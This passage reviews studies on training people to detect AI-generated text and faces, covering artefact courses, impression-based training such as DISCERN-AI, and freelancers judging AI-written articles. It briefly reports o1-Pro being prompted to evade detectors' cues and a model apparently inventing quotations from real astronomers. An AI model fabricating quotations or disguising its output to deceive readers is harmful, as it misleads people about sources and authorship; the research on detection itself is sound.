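Milička and colleagues conclude that explicit feedback can teach people to tell AI text from human text. Their experiment supports this for one model during one session. They did not retest participants later, so it is unknown whether the gain lasted. Newer models also existed by the time the article appeared.

The result also applies less directly to everyday reviewing because readers judged passages in pairs. A teacher with a suspicious essay has no second version by a known human author to compare it with. Readers comparing a pair only need to notice that one passage is vaguer than the other, but readers judging a single passage need to know how vague human writing normally is. The conversion to 61% on single passages assumes that readers know this, so the real figure could be lower.

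The language may also have helped. Milička and colleagues point out that Czech makes up less than 1% of the training data of most language models. GPT-4o's Czech may therefore have had more recognisable patterns than its English would.

Results on other texts suggest that accuracy could change a lot with a second model. In *Confidence without consensus?*, reviewers could not reliably tell AI-written urology abstracts from human ones, and most of their difficulty came from one model, Claude, whose abstracts seemed almost as human as the real ones. Kalashnikova and colleagues also found, using texts in ten genres, that readers' accuracy depended on which model had written the text. Trained reviewers therefore need to apply what they learned to other models' writing even before the next release, because the people whose texts they check can choose among several models.

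A change in the kind of text may cause similar trouble. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested simple classifiers, programs that sort texts into categories, on German chat messages, newspaper articles and textbook summaries. The classifiers could detect differences between human and AI texts in ordinary features of vocabulary and style, but no single rule worked for all three kinds of text. Some features that marked AI writing in one collection marked human writing in another. People might be better than these classifiers at finding general cues, but a reader who trains on news could still misjudge chat messages by applying a rule that is reversed for them.

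Someone who wants to fool reviewers can also exploit the cues they rely on. Jakesch and colleagues generated many profiles and used a program trained on readers' past judgements to select the 20% that seemed most likely to pass as human. Readers judged 65.7% of these profiles to be human-written, compared with 51.7% of the profiles that people had written. This worked because readers shared mistaken ideas, but the method needs only a record of what readers believe, correct or not. If a training course taught thousands of people the same cues, a deceiver could select texts that avoid those cues without waiting for a better model.

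Newer experiments that would fill these gaps are hard to find. The closest is a Korean study that followed the same three readers, all undergraduates in Korean language and literature, through three sets of essays by school students and four language models. *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (Park and Han, 2026) reports that the readers judged the first set by intuition, learned the true sources, and then helped write a scoring guide, which they applied to fresh essays. The abstract of an earlier version, *From Intuition to Calibrated Judgment*, reports that the readers' majority vote became more accurate. But the study had no untrained group, so the improvement may have come from easier essays rather than training. The AI essays in at least the first two sets also came from the same four models, so the second set did not test the readers on newer ones.

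The later version analyses the readers' scores for writing quality, which point to a difficulty in teaching such cues. Student essays scored highest, or tied for highest, on creativity and natural phrasing, so those qualities look like promising signs of a human author. But the three readers also agreed least on them, so people trained to look for natural phrasing may not see it in the same places.

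Other recent work has not yet tested training on people. *Can AI and Media Literacy Guidance Improve AI-Generated Content Detection?* reports a rise in accuracy from 85.75% to 94.25% on mixed texts and images, but its 20 participants were AI agents simulating young adults. *Show, Don't TELL* (2026) presents a program that detects AI text and explains its verdicts, and suggests that people could learn from the explanations. Such a program could give feedback on texts of unknown origin, including those from a new model, but readers would also learn its mistakes.

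## Training experiments with faces and images

AI-made images often contain visible defects, such as a sixth finger or an earring that merges with the ear, so most experiments on training people to recognise these images have taught them to look for defects. A few researchers have instead taught people to notice the overall impression a face makes, such as how symmetrical or memorable it is, because they expect real and AI-made faces to keep differing in these ways after the defects disappear.

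Many of these experiments used faces from StyleGAN, a family of image generators from the chip maker Nvidia. StyleGAN is a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one neural network produces images and a second learns to distinguish them from photographs. Training the two against each other improves both. Most newer generators, including Midjourney and Stable Diffusion, use diffusion instead. A diffusion model starts with random noise and removes it step by step to produce an image that fits a written prompt.

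Untrained people often do worse than chance on StyleGAN faces, because they call the fakes real more often than they call real photographs real. Researchers call this AI hyperrealism. People who are reliably wrong must already perceive some difference between the two kinds of face, so training may only need to teach them which kind is fake.

### Five minutes on artefacts

Gray and colleagues' five-minute course showed people defects in six StyleGAN3 faces, such as a tooth in the middle of the mouth or hair that met the face oddly. It did this both before and after ten practice judgements with feedback. The 664 participants included 283 super-recognisers, people with exceptional skill at recognising faces. Each participant took the test either with or without the training.

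Typical observers who judged one face at a time had a detection rate of 31% without training and 51% with it. Among super-recognisers, the rate was 41% without training and 64% with it. The average d′ and c in each group imply that the false alarm rate rose with training from about 46% to 51% among typical observers and stayed at 36–37% among super-recognisers.

Both groups got better at telling the faces apart, with d′ rising by 0.42 for typical observers and 0.71 for the other group, and both lost a bias towards answering "real". But the typical observers' d′ rose only from −0.49 to −0.07, so the training removed their hyperrealism and left them no better than guessing.

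Other groups saw a real and a synthetic face side by side. Training raised accuracy from 42% to 48% among typical observers and from 54% to 64% among super-recognisers. Measured in d′, these gains were a little over half as large as those on single faces.

The training also made people slower. Typical observers spent about 3.0 seconds on each face after training, compared with 1.6 seconds without it, so some of the gain may have come from looking longer. Looking longer is not enough by itself, though, because another untrained group spent 2.3 seconds on each face and did no better than the group that spent 1.6.

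Selecting super-recognisers made about as much difference as training people. Untrained super-recognisers had a d′ about 0.51 higher than untrained typical observers, which is slightly more than typical observers gained from the course. The two advantages also seem to be separate, because the course taught people to notice artefacts and helped super-recognisers at least as much as it helped others. It should have helped them less if they were already good at noticing artefacts. Dolan (2026), in *Why most people fail to spot AI-generated faces*, describes research suggesting that they respond to how average-looking AI faces are. An employer could combine selection with training, but should not expect too much from selection. *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds*, from the Australian National University, calls the super-recognisers' advantage modest and notes that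 some ordinary observers did better than they did.

### Better judgement or more suspicion

Three other experiments with artefacts show how much the results depend on false alarms. In *A Study of Training Strategies on Enhancing Human Detection of AI-Synthesized Faces*, Chen, Seo and colleagues (2025) asked 237 people to judge three rounds of 32 faces, half of them real, with training before the second and third rounds. One group learned about artefacts in accessories, skin and backgrounds. Another saw real faces followed by a synthetic face of the same sex and race, to give them a sense of how a generator works. The third group received both kinds of training.

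In *Training humans for synthetic face image detection* (2025), Rehman, Meier and colleagues taught people to inspect a face region by region, starting with the ears and eyes, and showed them common artefacts. Half of the 184 participants received this training midway through the test, and the rest had a coffee break. In *AI Synthesised Faces* (2025), McGuire, Nightingale and Taylor compared people who had taken a tutorial on artefacts with people who had not, using both GAN and diffusion faces.

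The table compares people before and after their first training session, or untrained people with trained ones where the researchers used separate groups. Some values are estimates based on the papers' published averages.

| | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Change in d′ | Change in c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray and colleagues, super-recognisers | 41% → 64% | 37% → 36% | +0.71 | −0.34 |
| Gray and colleagues, typical observers | 31% → 51% | 46% → 51% | +0.42 | −0.35 |
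| Chen and colleagues | 52% → 71% | 36% → 41% | +0.39 | −0.32 |
| Rehman and colleagues | 58% → 79% | 21% → 37% | +0.16 | −0.54 |
| McGuire and colleagues | 55% → 77% | 44% → 65% | +0.08 | −0.57 |

Every course raised the detection rate by about 20 points, but the gain in sensitivity ranged from substantial to almost nothing. All the courses also made people more inclined to answer "AI-made". In the experiment by Gray and colleagues, this corrected an earlier tendency to answer "real". The people McGuire and colleagues trained had no such tendency beforehand, and after training they called about two-thirds of the real faces fake.

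McGuire and colleagues found that trained people were right 62% of the time and untrained people 55%. That difference was statistically significant, but the difference in d′, which measures how well people tell real faces from AI-made ones, was not. Accuracy was misleading here because of the mix of faces. The figures fit together only if about two-thirds of the faces were AI-made, so answering "AI-made" more often was bound to raise the score. With equal numbers of real and AI-made faces, both groups would have scored about 55%.

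The small average gain in the experiment by Rehman and colleagues is misleading in a different way, because it combines easy fakes with hard ones. Before training, people called 25% of the GAN faces and 21% of the real faces synthetic, so they could barely tell them apart. After training, the figures were 63% and 37%, and d′ on GAN faces had risen from about 0.1 to 0.7. The detection rate for diffusion faces, already 89% before training, rose to 95%, but the extra false alarms cancelled out that gain. The coffee-break group changed very little on either kind. The training therefore taught people something about GAN faces, but it also led them to call more real faces synthetic. But each half of the test contained only four faces of each synthetic kind, so a few unusual images could have produced much of this pattern.

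More training of the same kind can reduce accuracy. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, the second session did not improve the detection rate, and the group that studied only artefacts fell from 59% to 54% accuracy on real faces. The people in that group who had done best at the start declined most, from 76% to 54% on real faces over the whole experiment, while the best starters in the other two groups fell by six to nine points. Chen and colleagues suspect that the cause was the lesson, which showed only synthetic faces. People learning to search for flaws also need to see how many flaws real photographs contain.

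### A test on a second generator

Chen and colleagues took all their training images from StyleGAN3, but half of the synthetic faces in each round of the test came from its predecessor, StyleGAN2. Their experiment is therefore one of the few that provide any evidence on whether training transfers to images from a different generator.

Over the three rounds, people caught 78.3% of the StyleGAN3 faces and only 50.5% of the StyleGAN2 faces, so faces from the newer generator were easier to spot. This is probably because of how the researchers chose the images. They took the StyleGAN2 faces from an earlier collection without obvious defects, but they generated the StyleGAN3 faces themselves and ignored small details such as pupils and teeth when rejecting poor ones. Selection can matter more than the version of the generator. Untrained people caught about 68% of Chen and colleagues' StyleGAN3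 faces, while untrained typical observers caught only 31% of the StyleGAN3 faces that Gray and colleagues picked.

People trained on StyleGAN3 images seem to have improved just as much on StyleGAN2 images, which the training left out, although Chen and colleagues conclude that the learning did not carry over well. After the first session, the detection rate rose from about 36% to 59% on StyleGAN2 and from about 68% to 84% on StyleGAN3. d′, which takes false alarms into account, rose by about 0.45 on StyleGAN2 and 0.40 on StyleGAN3. People found StyleGAN2 harder both before and after the training.

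This result is encouraging, but it is weak evidence that training will still help when the next generator is released. Chen and colleagues had no untrained group, so some of the improvement may have come from practice that would have helped with any generator. StyleGAN2 and StyleGAN3 are also closely related and were trained on the same collection of photographs. Finally, participants trained on the newer generator and were tested on the older one, which is the reverse of what reviewers need to do.

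### Tips, examples and practice

A printed list of artefacts to look for is the cheapest kind of training. In 2023, Bray, Johnson and Kleinberg tested such advice on StyleGAN2 faces. Some people read the advice once, some also got reminders during the test, and others just looked at labelled examples of synthetic faces. According to Gray and colleagues, each of these groups was right about 60% of the time, compared with 51% for the untrained group, but the differences were not statistically significant. The experiment is best described as inconclusive, because a gain of about nine points would be respectable if it were real. Kamali and colleagues, however, cite it as evidence that checklists without examples or feedback do not work.

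Geissler and colleagues compared several training formats directly, using images of all kinds, not only faces. They randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to no training or to one of five short lessons. The first gave written tips about typical errors, such as merged fingers and impossible reflections. The second added an example image to each tip, and the third turned the same examples into a timed game of finding the error. The fourth gave people ten images to judge, with feedback but no tips, and the fifth explained how image generators work.

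The best of these lessons improved recognition of AI-made images by up to 13 percentage points without making people doubt real ones. According to Kamali and colleagues, the most effective lesson combined tips with examples. That fits the weak results for checklists, since a phrase like "dysfunctional objects" means little to someone who has never seen an example, such as a saucer floating beneath a cup. But ten images may be too few to test feedback fairly. Feedback helped readers of Czech text over 17 pairs.

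Geissler and colleagues also tested people again after two weeks, using images each person had not yet seen, so that nobody could score well by remembering particular pictures. In their summary of the results, they report the 13 points but no separate figure for the later session. Both sets of images came from the same mixture of sources, including Midjourney, DALL-E 3 and fakes that had gone viral, so the later test measures whether people remember the training, but not whether it still works as AI images improve.

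### Intelligence analysts

The participants in most of these experiments were online volunteers with no professional stake in the answer. Kamali and colleagues trained 32 US government intelligence analysts, some with experience in digital forensics. An expert gave them a 30-minute talk with many examples. The examples included real photographs with compression and focus problems, to show that a flaw does not prove an image is AI-made.

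Every analyst judged 40 images before the talk and 40 afterwards. If the second 40 had happened to be easier, the analysts would have seemed to improve even if they had learned nothing. Kamali and colleagues therefore used a counterbalanced design. They divided the images into Set A and Set B and randomly assigned the analysts to two groups. One group judged Set A before the talk and Set B after it, and the other did the reverse. Each set was judged both by analysts who had heard the talk and by analysts who had not, so the difference between their scores cannot come from the difficulty of the images.

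The published regression results imply these accuracies:

| | Before the talk | After the talk |
|---|---|---|
| First group | Set A: 72% | Set B: 73% |
| Second group | Set B: 68% | Set A: 78% |

Kamali and colleagues report that training raised accuracy by 9 percentage points from a baseline of 72%. They report gains of 14.2 points on real photographs and a non-significant 4 points on AI-made images, and conclude that the training mainly helped analysts recognise real photographs.

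The table does not support those figures. Trained analysts did about 5.5 points better than untrained ones on average, scoring 78% against 72% on Set A and 73% against 68% on Set B. The 9 points are the difference between the second group's improvement of 10 points and the first group's improvement of 1. Both groups had the same training, so that difference mostly reflects Set A being easier than Set B. The reported gain of 39.8 points for portraits is impossible, because analysts were right about 69.3% of portraits before the talk and the gain would take them to 109%.

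The same correction changes which images the training helped with. Accuracy rose by about 3 points on real photographs and 8 points on AI-made images, give or take a point for rounding. The analysts therefore did not become more suspicious of real photographs, which is a better result than most courses on artefacts have produced. But there is little sign of the large improvement that Kamali and colleagues describe.

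The 0.36 rise in d′ still holds, because the researchers calculated it by averaging over both groups. It is similar to the gain that Chen and colleagues found, on more varied images and with a smaller shift towards answering "AI-made". One remaining weakness is that every analyst heard the talk, so there is no way to tell how much a second round of judging alone would have helped. It probably would not have helped much, since the coffee-break group in Rehman and colleagues' experiment improved by only 0.2 points.

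Analysts with no forensic experience gained 9.2 points and those with more than a year of it gained 2.0, but each group had only about ten people. After the talk, fewer of the analysts' comments mentioned anatomy, and more mentioned implausible objects and waxy textures. These are features of images from the 2024 generators used for both the talk and the test, so the experiment doesn't show how long the talk stays useful.

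### Training on overall impressions

PsyPost's *People worse at detecting AI faces are more confident in their ability* describes a study of hyperrealism in which people misinterpreted several qualities of faces. They took well-proportioned and familiar-looking faces for human, although AI faces were more likely to look that way, and they made a similar mistake about how memorable a face was. A computer program given people's ratings of 14 such qualities could tell AI faces from human ones 94% of the time, so people could see the information they needed but were misinterpreting it.

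Dawel, George and colleagues (2026), in *Training humans to detect AI-generated faces*, built a course on this finding. They drew people's attention to six qualities (distinctiveness, memorability, proportionality, symmetry, attractiveness and expressiveness) without telling them how to use these to judge whether a face was AI-generated. All 45 participants improved on faces they had not seen before. Average accuracy nearly doubled, and the best participants were almost perfect. A control study in which people took the test twice ruled out practice as the explanation. People's confidence matched their accuracy only after training.

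MacLaurin, in *Humans trained to spot AI faces in battle against deepfake fraud*, reports that researchers at the University of Victoria in Canada repeated the training online with new people, who improved just as much. This is reassuring because the original result came from only 45 people.

The near-doubling of average accuracy may be less dramatic than it sounds. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so the average must have started around 50% or lower. On a test with equal numbers of real and AI faces, somebody who is right 35% of the time could reach 65% just by reversing every answer. Much of the average gain could therefore come from people learning that a symmetrical, pleasant face is a sign of AI, although the best performers must have learned more than that. Learning to use that cue would still be a real gain in sensitivity, because d′ would go from negative to positive, and it would explain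 how people improved so much in less than an hour.

A group at the University of Southampton developed a similar course, DISCERN-AI, which tells people more directly which qualities to trust. Seabrooke, Pattni and Higham describe it in *Enhancing Human Detection of Real and AI-Generated Hyperrealistic Faces*. According to the university's *Researchers help people detect AI faces* (2026), the course has three parts and takes 15 to 20 minutes. The first part corrects how people use cues that they interpret the wrong way round, such as proportion and familiarity. The second teaches useful cues that they overlook, such as a very polished image, and the third tells them to ignore useless ones, including smooth skin and smiles. According to the university's project outline, each block of practice covers one quality, and learners see a mix of real and AI faces, guess which are which and then get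 feedback.

In four experiments with 661 people, those trained with DISCERN-AI did better than chance on StyleGAN2 faces, while untrained people did worse. The Southampton researchers report that detection rates rose and false alarm rates fell, so added suspicion cannot explain the result. Most of the artefact courses raised both rates. A likely reason for the difference is that DISCERN-AI teaches people what both real and fake faces look like. They can then treat a memorable or quirky face as evidence that a photograph is real, instead of relying on the absence of visible defects, which proves very little.

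DISCERN-AI also has the best evidence of retention among these courses. In two of the four experiments, people who took a shortened version still scored above chance on a second test 20 days later. But that test also used StyleGAN2 faces, so people only had to remember cues that still worked.

### Whether impressions outlast artefacts

Dawel and colleagues suggest that training on overall impressions may stay useful for longer than training on artefacts, partly because artefacts are unintended by-products of a particular generator. Scientific American's *How to spot an AI-generated face, according to science* (2026) notes that such glitches can disappear with a software update or a different prompt. A fraudster can also throw away any image with a visible defect.

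Some evidence suggests that artefact training fails once the artefacts are gone. Gray and colleagues point to two earlier experiments on morphed passport photographs, which blend two people's faces into one. Training helped when the researchers left blurred hair and jawlines in the pictures, but not when other researchers removed those defects and taught people subtler signs, such as smooth skin. Gray and colleagues expect the benefit of their own course to shrink for the same reason.

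A generator learns patterns that many faces share, so its output tends towards the average of the photographs it learned from. Average faces look symmetrical, well proportioned and rather forgettable. If this tendency comes from learning by example in general, a better generator will still have it, and might produce such faces with fewer distracting flaws.

That is plausible, but neither team has tested it. Dawel's team and the Southampton group both trained and tested people on StyleGAN faces. In the University of Aberdeen's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in the battle against deepfake fraud*, Dawel says that her team still needs to find out whether the training works on other AI-generated faces, and that it is working on making the benefits last. The evidence for durability is therefore an explanation of why StyleGAN faces look average, not a test on faces from a different generator.

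The explanation may not apply to diffusion models. Their users can ask for a crooked nose, a scar or an angry expression, and can generate a hundred faces and keep the most distinctive, whereas StyleGAN's output depends mostly on its training photographs. Untrained people also caught about nine in ten of the diffusion faces that Rehman and colleagues used, so these faces did not fool people the way StyleGAN faces do. If people already judge those faces correctly, a course that mainly corrects backwards beliefs would help them less. However, the study used only one diffusion system, and others may produce more convincing faces.

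Hyperrealism also depends on the photographs a generator learns from. Gray and colleagues found that people tended to be better at spotting synthetic faces that were not white, and Chen and colleagues found that synthetic faces of white men were the hardest to detect. A common explanation is that the generators learned mainly from white faces. A generator trained on a broader set of photographs could change which faces look too average, and reviewers would have to adjust.

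Even if the cues last, they may not suit every kind of photograph. Actors, models and people in professional portraits also tend to look symmetrical, attractive and well lit. A reviewer who has learned to distrust those qualities could do well on ordinary snapshots but reject many genuine pictures from a casting agency. False alarm rates measured on one collection of real faces do not show how large this problem would be in other collections.

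Researchers could test much of this directly by training one group on StyleGAN artefacts and another on overall impressions, and leaving a third untrained. They would then test all three on StyleGAN faces and on faces from several diffusion models. If the impressions group kept more of its d′ advantage over the untrained group on the diffusion faces, that would be good evidence for Dawel and colleagues' claim. Researchers could first check whether diffusion faces look unusually average at all. McGuire and colleagues collected ratings of familiarity, attractiveness and other qualities for both GAN and diffusion faces, but had not yet analysed the ratings when they published their preliminary results.

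## Experienced users and expert annotators

Most of the courses and games so far lasted less than an hour. People who edit or rewrite AI-generated text every week at work get far more practice. If this exposure alone builds skill, they should recognise AI text without a course. The strongest evidence that they can comes from *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, in which Jenna Russell, Marzena Karpinska and Mohit Iyyer hired freelancers to read whole articles and explain every judgement.

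### Nine readers and 300 articles

Russell and colleagues took 150 non-fiction articles from eight American publications, including the *New York Times* and *National Geographic*. They gave a language model each article's title, subtitle, section and approximate length, and asked it to write its own version. They divided the 300 articles into five experiments of 60, half of them human-written. The readers did not see the titles, which would have let them match up the pairs. They labelled each article as human or AI, rated their confidence from one to five, highlighted the passages that influenced them and wrote a paragraph explaining their decision. They received no feedback on which articles they had got wrong.

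Nine people completed the first experiment, in which GPT-4o wrote the AI articles. Four either did not use language models or used them only for tasks other than writing. These "nonexperts" had a detection rate of 56.7% and a false alarm rate of 51.7%, so they were close to guessing, although their average confidence was 4.03 out of five. The other five, whom the researchers call experts, often used models for writing tasks such as editing. Their detection rate was 92.7% and their false alarm rate was 4.0%. (The paper also gives the experts' false alarm rate as 3.3%, which matches their individual results.) These rates give a d′ of about 0.1 for the nonexperts and 3.2 for the experts. The gap is more than four times the largest gain in d′ from the courses on faces.

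Only the experts went on to the other four experiments. The majority vote of the five was wrong on one of the 300 articles.

### What the experts noticed

Nonexperts and experts both paid attention to vocabulary, but nonexperts treated any fancy or unusual word as a sign of AI, while experts knew the particular words that models overuse, such as "testament" and "crucial". Nonexperts also expected people to write more grammatically than machines, although the human articles contained more errors. They flagged many human articles as AI-generated because they took a neutral tone as a sign of AI. The Czech readers had similar false beliefs before they received feedback.

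Across the five experiments, the experts cited vocabulary in 53.1% of their explanations and sentence structure, such as a habit of listing exactly three things, in 35.9%. They also noticed broader qualities, citing originality in about a quarter of explanations and quotations in 22.3%. The quotations often stood out because everyone in the article spoke the same way.

Only 7.2% of the explanations mentioned factual accuracy. In the RoFT game, where the models were weaker, players did best when they noticed errors in content. The experts mostly recognised GPT-4o and its successors by style, so their success is weak evidence that they could find a wrong answer.

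The one article that the majority missed is about the search for a ninth planet and quotes real astronomers, including Konstantin Batygin of Caltech. The model had received little more than a headline and a request for expert quotations, so it almost certainly made up what they said. The three experts who relied most on vocabulary and sentence structure found too little to call the article AI-generated. A fact-checker could have found the fault in the quotations by telephoning Batygin, without considering who wrote the article.

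### A new model in the middle of the study

The second experiment used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from Anthropic, to test whether the experts had only learned to spot patterns specific to ChatGPT. In the third, GPT-4o paraphrased its own articles sentence by sentence. OpenAI then released o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, while the study was still running. The fourth experiment used o1-Pro, a more powerful version. None of the experts had seen output from this kind of model before.

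For the fifth experiment, the researchers paid each expert $45 for a list of the clues they looked for, and combined the lists into a guidebook. They gave it to o1-Pro with instructions to write articles that would fool a reader who knew the guidebook. The table shows how many of the 30 AI articles in each experiment each expert caught, with the number of the 30 human articles they wrongly flagged in brackets.

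| | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o, paraphrased | o1-Pro | o1-Pro, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | 29 (1) | 30 (0) | 30 (0) | 29 (2) | 27 (7) |
| Annotator 2 | 29 (0) | 24 (9) | 26 (3) | 27 (3) | 26 (3) |
| Annotator 3 | 26 (2) | 30 (0) | 28 (0) | 5 (0) | 0 (1) |
| Annotator 4 | 27 (2) | 29 (4) | 30 (3) | 30 (0) | 30 (0) |
| Annotator 5 | 28 (0) | 28 (2) | 28 (0) | 28 (0) | 28 (0) |
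| Average | 27.8 (1.0) | 28.2 (3.0) | 28.4 (1.2) | 23.8 (1.0) | 22.2 (2.2) |
| Majority vote | 30 (0) | 30 (0) | 30 (0) | 29 (0) | 30 (0) |

The five annotators' average detection rate fell from 94.7% on paraphrased GPT-4o articles to 79.3% on o1-Pro articles, entirely because of Annotator 3. The other four averaged 95.0% on both sets. Annotator 3 caught 28 of the 30 paraphrased GPT-4o articles but only five of the 30 o1-Pro articles. In the last experiment, this annotator caught none of the AI articles and labeled 59 of all 60 articles human.

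Annotator 3 had started relying on a new cue, formality. None of this annotator's explanations for the second and third experiments mentioned it, but two-thirds of those for o1-Pro did, as did 83.3% of those for the disguised articles. Annotator 3 took contractions, slang and words like "just" and "actually" as signs of a human author, but o1-Pro used them often.

Earlier scores did not predict this. On the Claude and paraphrased articles together, Annotator 3 was right 118 times out of 120, second only to Annotator 1, who made no mistakes. Annotator 4 was right 112 times, but then judged all 120 articles in the o1-Pro experiments correctly.

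Annotator 2 had a smaller drop with Claude, from 59 correct answers out of 60 on GPT-4o to 45. This annotator relied more than the others on AI vocabulary and did not know which words Claude overuses. But three other experts who had also never used Claude each caught at least 29 of its 30 articles. The only expert who had used it, Annotator 5, caught 28. Most of the skill therefore transferred from one company's model to another's, at least for readers who did not rely on a list of words.

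Annotator 1's 90% detection rate on the disguised articles overstates their performance, because they also flagged seven of the 30 human articles in that experiment, compared with one in the first.

Vocabulary survived the changes better as a cue than names did. Experts mentioned typical AI words even more often for the paraphrased articles than for the originals. They cited vocabulary in 57.1% of correct explanations for o1-Pro's articles, but only 42.3% for those written to avoid such words. About two-thirds of the GPT-4o and Claude articles mentioned somebody called Emily or Sarah, which only Annotator 1 noticed, but o1-Pro tended to use the names of real people. Its articles written to avoid typical AI words still gave these people titles such as "Dr." more often than human writers did.

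The two most consistent experts looked at how an article worked as a whole. Annotator 4 considered its flow, how specific the details were and why somebody would have written it. Annotator 5, who caught 28 of 30 AI articles every time, often considered whether the quotations sounded natural. Such cues may last longer than particular words, because a model can avoid a word more easily than it can find something specific to report. Only one or two people used each approach, so the pattern may be a coincidence.

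### How the majority vote hid the failures

A majority of five needs three votes, so once Annotator 3 stopped recognising AI articles, three of the other four had to recognise each one. If each of those four catches 95% of AI articles and their mistakes are independent, at least three will catch a given article 98.6% of the time, compared with 99.9% for a majority of five such readers. Over 30 AI articles, that difference adds less than half a missed article on average.

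The vote therefore gives little warning that readers are failing. If a second expert had failed as completely as Annotator 3, the remaining three would all have had to agree, and the vote's detection rate would have dropped to about 86%. A third such failure would have reduced the rate to nearly zero.

Voting works well when readers make different mistakes, and these experts' mistakes differed partly because they looked for different cues. Russell and colleagues suggest teaching every expert most of the useful cues. That would probably improve each expert's score on current models, but it could make them more likely to make the same mistakes when a new model stops producing those cues.

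The majority vote did clearly reduce false alarms. Individual experts wrongly flagged human articles in 42 of 750 readings, or 5.6%, while the majority flagged none of the 150 human articles. With a sample this small, the majority's true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 2%.

Few workplaces can afford five readers for each text. The researchers paid about $2.82 per reading, so a five-person vote cost about $14 per article and took roughly half an hour of combined reading time. A teacher or editor usually works alone, and one of these experts, chosen at random, would have caught 74% of the disguised articles.

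### Experience or selection

The paper's main text says that the researchers recruited four more people with backgrounds like that of their best reader, and that all four performed similarly well. The appendix shows that the researchers found these four by testing ten candidates. Of the five freelancers they had tested first, only Annotator 1, who edited AI text every day, did well. The ten candidates often used language models, had edited AI-generated text and had worked as writers or editors. They took a short test of five articles, each of which at most two of the first five freelancers had judged correctly. Five candidates got at least four right and went on to judge the full set of 60 articles, where the pass mark was 54. Four of them passed, including Annotator 3, who scored exactly 54.

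Six of the ten experienced users did not qualify as experts, and the published averages leave them out. The 92.7% detection rate was bound to be high because it comes from the articles that the researchers used to choose the experts. But the experts were not just lucky, since they were right 92% and 95% of the time on the new articles in the second and third experiments.

It is less certain that using AI made them good at this. Counting those who failed the screening, five of the 11 people who often used AI for writing became experts, compared with none of the four others. If experience made no difference, all five would still have come from the larger group about 15% of the time. This comparison may understate the experienced users' ability, since some who failed the short test might have passed the long one. The results of the short test are more encouraging. Someone guessing has a 19%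 chance of getting at least four of the five answers right, so about two people in ten would pass by luck. Five passed, even though the articles were chosen because they had fooled most earlier readers. Experienced users probably have an advantage, but many are much worse than the five experts.

Even that advantage may have existed before they used AI. People who notice small differences in wording may be more likely to take editing work, and they might have been good at spotting AI text from the start, just as super-recognisers are better than others at spotting synthetic faces even before any training.

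Three of the four nonexperts did language work, including a writer and a copywriter who also taught English, but had used AI only a few times or never. The fourth worked in finance and operations and used ChatGPT and other models every day, though not for writing. Neither language work nor daily AI use was enough for these four people, so the skill may depend on reading AI prose closely.

Editing with AI could plausibly teach people to recognize AI writing. An editor who asks ChatGPT for some drafts and gets others from human colleagues knows the source of each, so she sees labelled examples of both kinds of writing all day, even though nobody corrects her guesses. Somebody who uses a chatbot to fix spreadsheet formulas sees much less prose and has no reason to study its style. To find out whether editing with AI produces the skill, researchers would have to randomly assign people to do it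 for several months and test them before and after against a group that did not.

### Familiar with AI or widely read

Larger studies of ordinary readers have found mixed results on whether exposure helps. In the Czech experiment by Milička and colleagues, people who often used language models did no better than others. This does not contradict the experts' results, because the experiment measured how often people used the models, not their editing experience. Its passages were also only about 100 words long, while the articles the experts read typically had 600 to 800 words and so many more places for a cue to appear. Length alone cannot explain the experts' success, though, because the nonexperts read the same articles.

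*Bot or not* (2026), by Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University, describes two experiments with short stories that found a link with familiarity. The researchers took three stories by human authors and generated three similar ones with ChatGPT. Participants read one human story and one AI story, and said which was which. According to a Polish news report, TVN24's *Nie odróżniali tekstów AI od tych napisanych przez ludzi. Wyniki nowego badania*, 39.93% of the 424 people in one experiment were right, as were 51.97% of the 481 in the other.

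Sears and Weisberg summarise this as no better than chance, but the first result is clearly worse than chance. With 424 people, the standard error is about 2.4 percentage points, so luck would hardly ever produce a score ten points below 50%. As with StyleGAN faces, many people must have noticed a difference and misread it. In an earlier experiment in the same study, people rated the AI stories as better written and more absorbing, but they also rated any story higher when they believed a person had written it. This may explain the mistake, since readers who assume that people write better will tend to attribute the better story to the human.

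People who considered themselves knowledgeable about AI identified the stories more accurately, while those who considered themselves knowledgeable about fiction did not. Weisberg thinks that familiarity with AI helped people recognise habits such as frequent dashes and sentences built on "not just X, but also Y". They may also have known that ChatGPT can write an engaging story. Dropping the belief that the worse story must be the machine's could raise accuracy from 40% to 50%, even if nobody recognised these habits. Each person judged only one pair and rated their own expertise, so the experiments cannot separate these explanations. The stories also came from an old model, which The Indian Express' *AI-written stories fool readers just fine. It is knowing that ruins it* identifies as ChatGPT 4.0.

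Knowing literature did not help, which is surprising because the stories differed in literary ways. Weisberg says that the AI versions usually stated their message outright, while the human authors left readers to infer it. 404 Media's *AI Fiction Is Easy to Detect Because It's Stupid and Bad* describes an analysis of more than 50,000 AI-generated stories, which also found that they over-explain their themes and favour tidy plots with a single thread. A well-read person may notice that a story explains too much without knowing that this is a sign of AI writing.

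Results from one of the nine freelancers also suggest that close experience of AI can help with fiction. In a pilot study, this freelancer, Annotator 1, caught 96.7% of AI-generated stories, while the nonexperts averaged 62.5%. The published false alarm rates, 93.3% for Annotator 1 and 77–80% for the nonexperts, are probably the shares of human stories they recognised correctly, since the researchers say that nonexperts did better on stories than on articles. The human stories came from Reddit and were full of slang and capital letters, which made them easier to recognise than published fiction.

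Experts in other subjects have had similar trouble. In one study in Ramos's review, 45 psychologists and psychotherapists could not distinguish AI-written mental health advice from that of experts. In another, 63 university lecturers recognised 57% of AI-written academic passages and 64% of human ones, which gives a d′ of about 0.5. These professionals know what good advice or a good thesis looks like, but good AI text can have the same qualities.

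### Beyond the models of 2024

Russell and colleagues recruited experienced users, most of whom did not qualify, and trained nobody. They only conjecture that training would make experts better. Even so, recent work sometimes treats their five experts as proof that people can learn to recognise AI text from a course. *Beyond Detection* (2026) cites them and argues that if people can be trained to do this, students and teachers must learn it.

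*Is This Book AI-Generated?* is more cautious about readers who accuse authors in Amazon reviews of using AI. Its sample consists of books about AI, whose readers probably use language models a lot, but it leaves open whether these readers recognize AI writing or are mistaken. Outside experiments, it can be hard to check such accusations. Readers accused three of the five winners of the 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize of using AI, and a detection program gave the same result, but according to Digital Trends, a separate check by the prize's publisher was inconclusive.

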